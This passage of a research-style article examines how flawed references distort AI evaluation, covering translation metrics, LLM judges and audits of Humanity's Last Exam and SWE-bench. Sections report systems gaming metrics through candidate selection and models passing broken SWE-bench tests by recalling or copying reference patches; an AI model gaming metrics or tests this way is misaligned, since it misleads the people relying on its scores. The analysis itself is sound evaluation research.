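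It is unclear what these correlations measure. A translation without marked errors has an MQM score of zero, so all 288 should have the same expert rating, and nothing can correlate with a constant. The average scores are easier to interpret, but they don't isolate the effect of a flawed reference. chrF fell from 59.9 to 52.2 when the other reference was flawed, but CometKiwi, which doesn't use the reference, also gave those segments clearly lower scores, so they may be harder to translate.

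### Scoring without a reference

Using reference-free metrics is the obvious way to avoid bad references. Deutsch and colleagues made the main argument against relying on these metrics, which is that each one amounts to a translation model and so favours systems that resemble that model.

They showed this most directly with Prism-src, which scores a translation by the probability a particular translation model assigns to it. That model's own output gets the top score almost by definition. Prism-src scored only one of the German–English systems in WMT's 2019 competition lower than the human reference.

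Another test used COMET-QE, a metric trained on human ratings. An ordinary system generated a list of candidate translations, and the test kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. For German–English, this raised the score from 0.347, the best result in the competition, to 0.478. On metrics that use references, outputs chosen in these ways were often average or worse.

Deutsch and colleagues took the translation that each reference-free metric scored highest and used it as the reference for an ordinary similarity metric. The resulting system scores correlated at 0.95 with those from Prism-src and 0.92 with those from COMET-QE. In effect, a reference-free metric compares every system with a hidden reference, and a system that improves on it loses points for being different.

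They had no human ratings for their optimised outputs, so they judged them with reference-based metrics, which would penalise a translation for improving on the reference. Those metrics were a reasonable stand-in for human ratings of 2019 systems but would be much less so today. They acknowledge that an earlier study of Prism-src found no evidence that the bias distorted its ranking of systems. Their evidence that metrics like Prism-src can be gamed is stronger than their evidence that the rankings are wrong.

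Developers now have a strong incentive to game automatic metrics. A system can produce many candidates and submit the one with the best estimated quality. It can also use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar, on some metric, to all the others. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which the organisers published before the human results were in, warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use these techniques. For 2026 the organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

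Newer reference-free metrics are better, but they still have trouble telling good translations apart. Kanojia and colleagues tested three of them on 25,824 translations that people had rated for WMT25. For pairs of translations of the same text, each metric's ranking matched the human ranking 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For whole systems, they compared the metric and human rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The best metric, MetricX-24, reached 0.29, and XCOMET only 0.12.

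Even imperfect references still help. Kanojia and colleagues report that metrics using references were among those that agreed best with human judgements in WMT's 2025 evaluation task. Noh and colleagues show the trade-off on older metrics. COMET's average correlation with experts was 0.312 with a reference and 0.236 without one, but the version without a reference identified the improved translation in 54% of cases, compared with 1% for the version with one. A reference adds information on most segments but is misleading on those where the machine did better than the reference, and such segments are becoming more common.

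If a reference-based metric and its reference-free version give a translation sharply different scores, the reference may be at fault. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, this gap distinguished damaged references from clean ones fairly well when the damaged references contained untranslated words or the wrong sentence. With XCOMET, it did no better than chance when names had been swapped.

Another approach is to compare two translations directly. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained reference-free metrics that read the source and two translations and predict which is better and by how much. On WMT24 data, these did better than metrics that score one translation at a time but use the same training data and underlying models. Either translation could be a human's, so such a metric could rate a machine translation above a human one.

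The metrics don't need to be huge. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did. The organisers of WMT's 2026 evaluation task seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since the title of their findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), calls compact open models "competitive quality evaluators."

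### References made by machines

WMT's 2026 competition had many language pairs without a human reference. Kanojia and colleagues built machine-made substitutes, or pseudo-references, for 16 pairs, ten of which had no human reference. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents using up to five kinds of prompt, scored the translations with three reference-free metrics, and used a selection program to keep one translation of each document.

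The first version of the program chose 154 documents that language-detection software flagged as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms, Indonesian texts that the software took for Malay. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. The metrics had scored fluent text in a bigger neighbouring language above correct translations. Kim and colleagues found the same failure when the reference was in the wrong language.

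Choosing the candidate that agreed most with other top candidates reduced the number of documents in the wrong language to 87. Some remained because several models had made the same mistake, and their agreement counted in its favour. Kanojia and colleagues finally subtracted a penalty whenever the software detected the wrong language, which brought the count to zero. The metrics barely reflected the difference. Switching the penalty off brought back 162 documents in the wrong language and improved the average MetricX-24 score by only 0.05 on its 25-point scale.

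The pseudo-references worked surprisingly well for ranking systems. On 1,363 segments that had both pseudo-references and human references, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF against each kind and compared the rankings with human ratings. Kendall's τ was 0.83 with pseudo-references and 0.82 with human ones. Across all 16 language pairs, τ with pseudo-references was lower, at 0.63. They tested no other metric this way.

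Many of these references weren't very good. Human graders scored the translations the program had picked from a leading general-purpose model within two points of the strongest competitors on a 100-point scale. They scored those from an open model specialised in translation 14 to 17 points behind, and 24 points behind on spoken material. Scoring against a mediocre reference can apparently still rank 30 systems in roughly the right order.

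Scoring against pseudo-references is less reliable for ranking the best systems. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score of any system against the pseudo-references but came eighth in the human ratings. It had also written 23% of the pseudo-references, and a machine-written reference favours the system that wrote it, just as a human reference favours systems that write like its author.

### Back to human judges

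WMT relies on people for the final ranking. For 2026, it planned to have annotators evaluate every main entry except any that were obviously broken (WMT, 2026). In the new setup, annotators see three translations of the same document at once, according to the evaluation task's instructions (WMT, 2026). They mark the errors in each translation and then score it from 0 to 100. The score doesn't use a reference, so a system can't lose points for differing from one.

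The annotators' ability to spot errors then becomes the limit. The professional translators in the RATE study found 90% of the errors that WMT's 2024 annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the translators' errors. If two strong systems differ mainly in the errors that annotators miss, their scores will be about the same, whatever method WMT uses. Showing translations side by side may help, since a difference is easier to spot than an error, but it doesn't give the annotators more time or training.

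For 2026, the organisers encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. A corrected translation should be at least as good as the machine's draft, but it keeps much of the draft's wording, so similarity scoring is likely to favour the system that produced the draft. We also can't tell from a corrected translation what a professional would have written without the draft. For the pairs with no human translation, the 2026 results can rank the systems but can't show whether any of them beat a professional.

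## Language-model judges with and without a gold answer

Developers often use an LLM judge when human graders would cost too much, and they can give it a gold answer, a reference they take to be correct. A correct gold answer makes the judge much more accurate, but a wrong or incomplete one makes it reject good responses, including any that improve on the reference.

### What a correct reference adds

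In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 200 questions with clear right answers. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and worked with experts to write 160 new ones about business and finance. Six models answered every question, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then judged the 87% of responses with a clear verdict, using no reference, the judge's own answer as the reference, or a reference that a person had written or corrected.

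The corrections were necessary because GPT-4 had written MT-Bench's references, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

The study measures agreement between judge and analysts with Cohen's kappa,

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of verdicts on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

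| Judge and task | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, marking one response | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, marking one response | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, choosing between two | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The small Qwen model with human references did better than GPT-4o using its own answers as references at grading single responses (0.63 against 0.52), but worse at choosing between two responses (0.56 against 0.64). A good reference can therefore make up for a weaker judge, but not always.

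Human references helped most on questions the judge couldn't answer. When GPT-4o chose between two responses using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the analysts was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on those it had got wrong. With human references, the figures were 0.86 and 0.80. If a judge gets most questions right, its overall average can hide poor agreement on the ones it gets wrong, which are where a stronger model could show its advantage.

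The judges also did more than measure similarity to the reference. Using BLEU to choose the response most similar to the human reference gave a kappa of 0.02, and using the best text-embedding model gave 0.38. The weakest judge, given the same references, scored 0.50.

The experiment probably makes the human references look better than they are, because the analysts saw them while marking. An error in a reference could mislead the analysts and the judge in the same way and count as agreement. This is a small worry for these questions, since experts had checked the new references at least twice. But the experiment couldn't have shown what happens to a response that is better than its reference.

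The link between answering and judging may also be weaker than these results suggest. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges without references. They measured how well a judge's own success on a question predicted whether it graded another model's answer correctly, after controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. The judges were also generous, on average each overstating the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report similar generosity in experiments in three languages.

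### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human references to reach wrong answers in the same style. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the analysts fell from 0.69 with correct references to 0.21 with wrong ones. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference answer to a different question. When the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were right, agreement was 0.61, not significantly below the result with correct human references, so a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it.

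In another experiment, the judges made the opposite mistake and ignored the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones in four sets of factual questions. In one example, the correct reference is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. A "plausible swap" replaces him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and a "random swap" replaces him with an unrelated person. For each question, they wrote one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. The judge had to mark whether a response agreed with the reference it was given, so after the plausible swap it should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon". A judge that gave every response the same verdict would score 50%.

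| Judge, on science questions | Before random swap | After | Before plausible swap | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

In most of the new errors, the judge rejected a response that matched the false reference. The judges' own knowledge seems to be the cause, because accuracy barely changed when the false reference was the wrong answer the judge itself had given. Accuracy also fell more for famous names than for obscure ones, and more for permanent facts than for fast-changing ones. On science questions with randomly swapped references, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason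 step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges have the same weakness, but their GPT-5 results suggest otherwise. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary version.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the reference. A judge should follow a reference that is newer than its training data, such as one that names a new office-holder. But this test also counts following a false reference as a success, so a judge with a perfect score would reject the true answer every time the reference was wrong, just as an answer key does.

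The two experiments are consistent if judges overrule obviously wrong references and follow subtly wrong ones. Random swaps, which often produced absurd references, caused much larger drops than plausible swaps. Krumdick and colleagues' wrong references were worked solutions containing a mistake, and these misled judges even on questions the judges had answered correctly (κ = 0.22). Mistakes in real references are more likely to be subtle, since someone would probably have noticed an absurd one.

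### When the reference leaves out correct answers

A reference can also be true but incomplete or out of date. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines 26 short answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges that also had retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, a reference-based judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

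*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the same imbalance on legal questions. Human raters accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while a judge comparing them with the official answers accepted 62.1%. In 10.8% of all cases, the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, often because it was right but less specific than the official one. The judge accepted an answer that the raters rejected in only 0.9% of cases.

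So judges tend to be too generous without a reference and too strict with an incomplete one. Strictness lowers the scores of good systems more than those of weak ones, because only correct answers can be wrongly rejected. The legal judge accepted 85% of the answers that the human raters considered correct, so a system that got every question right would score 85% at that rate.

Feng and colleagues' remedy, FactForm, treats a match with the reference as correct but doesn't treat a mismatch as an error. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the evidence. Another call condenses the results into a short note. The judge then fills in a fixed form, which a program converts into a score. A match gets nearly full credit unless the response also contains a relevant false statement. If the response differs from the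 reference, the judge checks it against the note, or against its own knowledge if the note doesn't address the point.

They tested the method on 998 new answers, 384 of which had usable human labels. Correct answers lost 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 under three reference-based judges. Wrong answers gained 0.07, about the same as under the most lenient of the three.

FactForm's advantage came from answers originally labeled wrong. Among those labeled correct, a simple yes/no judge with the reference was more accurate. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer, and with a different model as the judge, its average error was no lower than that of the reference-based judges. It can recognize a correct answer missing from the reference if Wikipedia covers the fact, but it can't retrieve evidence for an unpublished result.

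### One good summary among many

For many tasks, no reference can be complete. Two good summaries of a news article can choose different facts, so a summary may include an accurate fact that the reference leaves out. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find factual errors in machine-written news summaries, and varied what else it could see. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

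| Material alongside the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A human reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The reference summary didn't help the judge on its own, and it made the judgments worse when added to the article. With both texts available, the judge apparently relied on the shorter reference instead of checking each sentence against the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because comparing two summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. They repeated the two reference conditions twice with nearly identical results, but only with this judge and this set of summaries.

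The opposite happened with questions that have a single right answer. A judge scored 0.645 with just the question and the response, 0.852 when also given background information, and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead. Adding the reference to the background information also helped. Part of the reference's gain comes from correct responses repeating it, which makes them easy to accept. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the reference was only slightly better than the background information (88% against 85%).

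### Two ways to make a better reference

There are even more acceptable ways to end a story than to summarize an article. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *REVISEVAL* that giving a GPT-4 judge human-written references lowered the correlation between its story scores and human ratings from 0.24 to 0.18 (Kendall's τ). For a judge based on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

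One solution is to make a new reference for each response. A model revises the response to improve the quality being evaluated, such as coherence, and the judge then scores the original using the revision as its reference. To compare two responses, the reviser rewrites one, chosen at random, using the other as guidance. Because the reference starts from the response, the judge doesn't penalise an unusual but valid approach, and differences between the response and its revision should point to real faults.

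With GPT-4 as both reviser and judge, the correlation for stories rose to 0.25, so the method mostly made up for the drop seen with human references. For translation, the correlation reached 0.41, about the same as with human references and better than the 0.35 without any. On three tests of whether the judge picks the response people prefer, average accuracy was 74.9% without a reference, 76.4% with GPT-4's own answer as the reference and 78.1% with a revision.

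These gains depend on the reviser. The Llama judge averaged 65.9% with its own revisions and 70.4% with GPT-4's. With GPT-4's plain answers as references it averaged 68.8%, so these helped more than the judge's own revisions. A reviser can also only fix faults it can find. If the response is already better than anything the reviser could write, the revision will either change nothing important or make the text worse, and the judge will then use the worse text as its standard.

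Lin and colleagues propose a simpler method, self-reference, in which the judge answers the question first and then uses its own answer as the reference. This raised the correlation between how well a model answers questions and how well it judges answers by about 0.35 on average, which makes it easier to choose a judge by its test scores. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, self-reference improved judging only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between tests.

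They also warn that a judge may penalise a correct response for not matching the judge's own wrong answer. The judge's answers then act as a faulty answer key, and a better model loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. GPT-4o's drop from 0.78 to 0.14 on the questions it got wrong suggests this happens in practice.

### Self-preference, length and confidence

Judging without a reference avoids the reference's mistakes but leaves more room for the judge's own biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish a judge's errors, which come from a lack of knowledge, from its biases, which come from features irrelevant to quality. In one of their examples, the question is which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. A judge with a length bias may prefer a wrong answer that begins "After detailed examination of the decimal values", and one with an assertiveness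 bias may prefer "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." They tested 18 judges for 12 such biases, counting only comparisons that the judge got right before they added the irrelevant feature, and found substantial biases that varied from judge to judge.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that a definite wrong answer can score higher than a hedged but more accurate one. This is a particular problem when evaluating strong models, because one that reports its uncertainty accurately could score below a weaker model that overstates its confidence.

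Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, is harder to measure. A judge that votes for its own answer may simply have written the better one. Restricting the test to questions where its answer was worse removes that explanation but leaves mostly questions the judge finds hard, so it may be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, kept the better answer it was competing against, and calculated

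self-preference = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer).

They applied this control to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the original self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers to reading questions 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often.

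The bias didn't disappear for every judge. On open-ended instructions, self-preference was about zero for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models, but 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. A panel of three other language models decided which answers were inferior, so this could mean either that stronger judges are more biased or that they looked biased when they were right and the panel was wrong.

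Studies of newer models disagree about whether judges favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found large raw differences in both directions. GPT-5.5 scored its own responses 0.86 points higher than others', and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences. A good reference is useful in either case. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers if they had written them, and that human references reduced this gap.

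Adding more judges doesn't fully solve these problems. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, takes the median score of three judges from different developers. This limits the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge but doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 wrong verdicts by one judge on a medical benchmark. Three other judges repeated them 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee neutrality either, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

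### A model better than the judge and the reference

Suppose a model gets every question right. The reference is wrong on a share e of them. The judge overrules a wrong reference with probability d, and wrongly rejects the model's answer with probability w when the reference is right. The model's score is then

1 − e(1 − d) − (1 − e)w.

If 10% of references are wrong, and the judge overrules 40% of those but also rejects 2% of the answers that match a correct reference, a perfect model scores 92.2%. It would score 90% with a judge that always followed the reference. If only 2% of references are wrong, the scores are 96.8% and 98%, respectively. Letting the judge overrule references therefore helps only when the references are poor or the judge is very good at spotting their mistakes.

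An average value of d also hides the most important cases. When the model is right and both the judge and the reference are wrong, d is close to zero because the judge has no good reason to overrule the reference. The model then loses credit on the questions where it outperforms both. If a developer uses the judge's scores as training rewards, the model will learn to avoid those correct answers.

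A judge that isn't given the reference can credit the model for a better answer, but not reliably. When GPT-4o chose between two responses without a reference, its agreement with the analysts was only 0.28 on questions it had itself got wrong. A judge weaker than the model may accept wrong answers as easily as correct ones it can't verify.

GPBam has its judges grade the reference solution as if it were another exam script, alongside two deliberately bad answers, which gives a model's score a useful point of comparison. But the judges see the reference solution while grading, so when they grade the reference they are comparing it with itself, and a better solution might still score lower than the reference.

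Human checks can focus on answers where the graders disagree. When Feng and colleagues tested FactForm, annotators looked up the facts for all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one reference-based judge. In these cases, the response may have been better than its reference. The annotators also checked a random 233 of the other 831 answers, because graders that agree can all be making the same mistake.

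## Exam keys and software tests that reject correct answers

Exams with answer keys and programming tasks with automated tests don't need a judge to mark them, but someone still has to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. Audits of two well-known benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified, found that many of strong models' apparent mistakes were due to faults in the key or the tests.

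### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by specialists in many fields. The organisers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tried the submitted questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong.

That filter makes the exam hard, but it also raises the share of questions whose key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 of every 100 submitted questions, and models can answer 80% of the other 95. The filter removes those 76 and leaves 19. It removes almost none of the 5 faulty questions, because a correct answer to one doesn't match the key. If all 5 remain, they make up 21% of the 24 questions left.

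Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed odd answers when it tried its own agent on the exam. It checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions, using human experts and AI, and concluded that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. It released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks, called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

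Scale AI did its own audit of a health-focused subset and found a disagreement rate of 18%, or 25% with a counting rule closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore seems to come from how much disagreement each required to count an answer as wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several AI models tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two separate teams of experts proposed corrections, models suggested others, and in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam, stayed "uncertain" because nobody could determine whether the question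 and answer were sound.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so Zhai and colleagues reported results separately for questions where the wording or the answer had changed. The scores below are percentages on text-only questions, averaged over five attempts.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
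|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Most models gained about a quarter as much on the whole exam as on the revised questions, so the revised questions must make up roughly a quarter of the exam. Correcting them raised every score but didn't change the ranking on the whole exam, except to break a tie between two models. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

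Correcting the key reduced Gemini's lead over DeepSeek from 15.5 points to 11.8, because Gemini had already scored 19% on the flawed questions and DeepSeek only 8%. If the key's errors had been independent of the models' errors, correcting them should have widened the gaps between models. Gemini may have been better at guessing what a badly worded question meant, made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or seen the published exam during training. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

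Flawed questions also made the models look more overconfident than they were. When those questions were revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error on them, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

Some of the corrections are clear, such as the one to an answer that blamed a paralysed eye nerve on damage to the wrong part of the brainstem. Others are more debatable. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. It asks what share of words the target should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer running this check on a real chip might well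 get a share below 1.

A bigger concern is that models helped make the repairs. Experts could re-examine a question because several strong models had all failed it, and the repair model was instructed to consider earlier models' answers. Experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues didn't treat agreement between models as proof. But similar models will still tend to match a corrected answer that a model first suggested, which could account for some of the 30-to-40-point gain on the revised questions.

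### How a working patch can fail the tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses tests instead of stored answers. Each problem is an issue that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer resolved with a patch, a set of changes to the code. A model gets the report and the old code and writes its own patch. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some failed before the developer's patch and passed afterwards, while others passed both times and check that nothing else has broken. The model's patch has to pass them all.

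Although tests check what code does, these can reject a patch that works, because they came with one particular patch, the reference, and often depend on its details. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples.

In the first, a user wants a diagram-drawing tool to read type hints, notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer's patch added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the user's report never mentions that function. A patch that reads type hints correctly but calls its function something else crashes the tests before they check anything.

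The other example comes from a mathematics library. The developer's patch fixed three problems in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI had tried to remove such problems in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies soon used as a standard measure of coding ability.

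By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

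### Passing by remembering the reference

Some models did pass tests that looked almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, which involved the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested more widely for memorisation in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the reference patch, and up to 15 turns to get the same information out of each model. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answer in its questions, a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models reproduced reference patches or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

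OpenAI gives examples of memorisation but doesn't report the share of tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. Flawed tests lower scores, while memorisation raises them most where the tests are flawed, because a model that has memorised the reference patch can use the same names. Near the top of the benchmark, a higher score could therefore mean that a model's patches look more like the reference, although the benchmark was meant to measure whether code works.

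OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that also reviewed the benchmark, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its own computers.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. When OpenAI checked for memorisation, it found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a whole reference patch. But the benchmark's tasks still came from the history of real projects, with tests that developers had written for their own patches.

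OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro and reported that the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark because almost 30% of the tasks were broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It asked the wider community to build new benchmarks. The Decoder reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories.

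These figures are hard to reconcile unless models passed some of the broken tasks. If 30% of tasks were impossible to pass without copying or memorising a solution, a model that did neither could score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Copying or memorisation could explain this, but so could flaws that make a model fail only some of the time.

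### Rechecking only the disagreements

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that a model had trouble with. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but using the results to correct a score can be misleading. Medical researchers had the same difficulty with chlamydia tests in the 1990s.

The accepted test was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a sample. Culture almost never gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. Newer tests that copy and detect the bacteria's DNA found many of the infections that culture missed. When researchers scored a new test against culture, they counted each of those correct detections as a false positive.

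Researchers tried to fix this with discrepant analysis. They ran both tests on every sample and used a third test to settle disagreements. Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that the method makes the new test look better than it is, even if the third test is perfect.

An invented example with 1,000 patients shows why. The new test detects 80% of infections, culture detects 70%, and their misses are independent. The new test also gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people.

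| Test results | Infected (100) | Healthy (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 56 | 0 |
| Only the new test positive | 24 | 9 |
| Only culture positive | 14 | 0 |
| Both negative | 6 | 891 |

When the new test is scored against culture, it appears to have 33 false positives, but 24 of these patients are infected. A perfect third test identifies all 24 and confirms the 14 infections that only culture found. Adding the 56 infections that both tests found, the researchers now count 56 + 24 + 14 = 94 infected patients. The new test detected 80 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of infections it detects) comes out at 85% instead of 80%. The researchers never recheck the six infected patients whom both tests missed, so they are counted as healthy and their results as correct.

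The bias gets worse if the tests miss the same people. Suppose culture also misses every infection that the new test misses. Both tests then miss the same 20 infected patients, discrepant analysis finds only the other 80 infections, and the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 100%.

Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, show the effect in data from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. They evaluated an immunoassay, which detects bacterial proteins, and used a DNA test to settle disagreements between the immunoassay and culture. The immunoassay's sensitivity was 87.0% when scored against culture alone and 92.3% after this discrepant analysis. But the DNA test had also found two infections among the 294 people who tested negative on both the immunoassay and culture. Counting those two as infected, along with every culture-positive patient,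 gives a sensitivity of 82.8%. If the DNA test had found nine infections in that group instead of two, sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

### The same mistake with an answer key

In an exam audit, the model corresponds to the new test and the answer key to culture. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them.

| Model's answer | Key right (900) | Key wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
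| Matches the key | 720 | 20 |
| Correct, but differs from the key | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong, and differs from the key | 180 | 20 |

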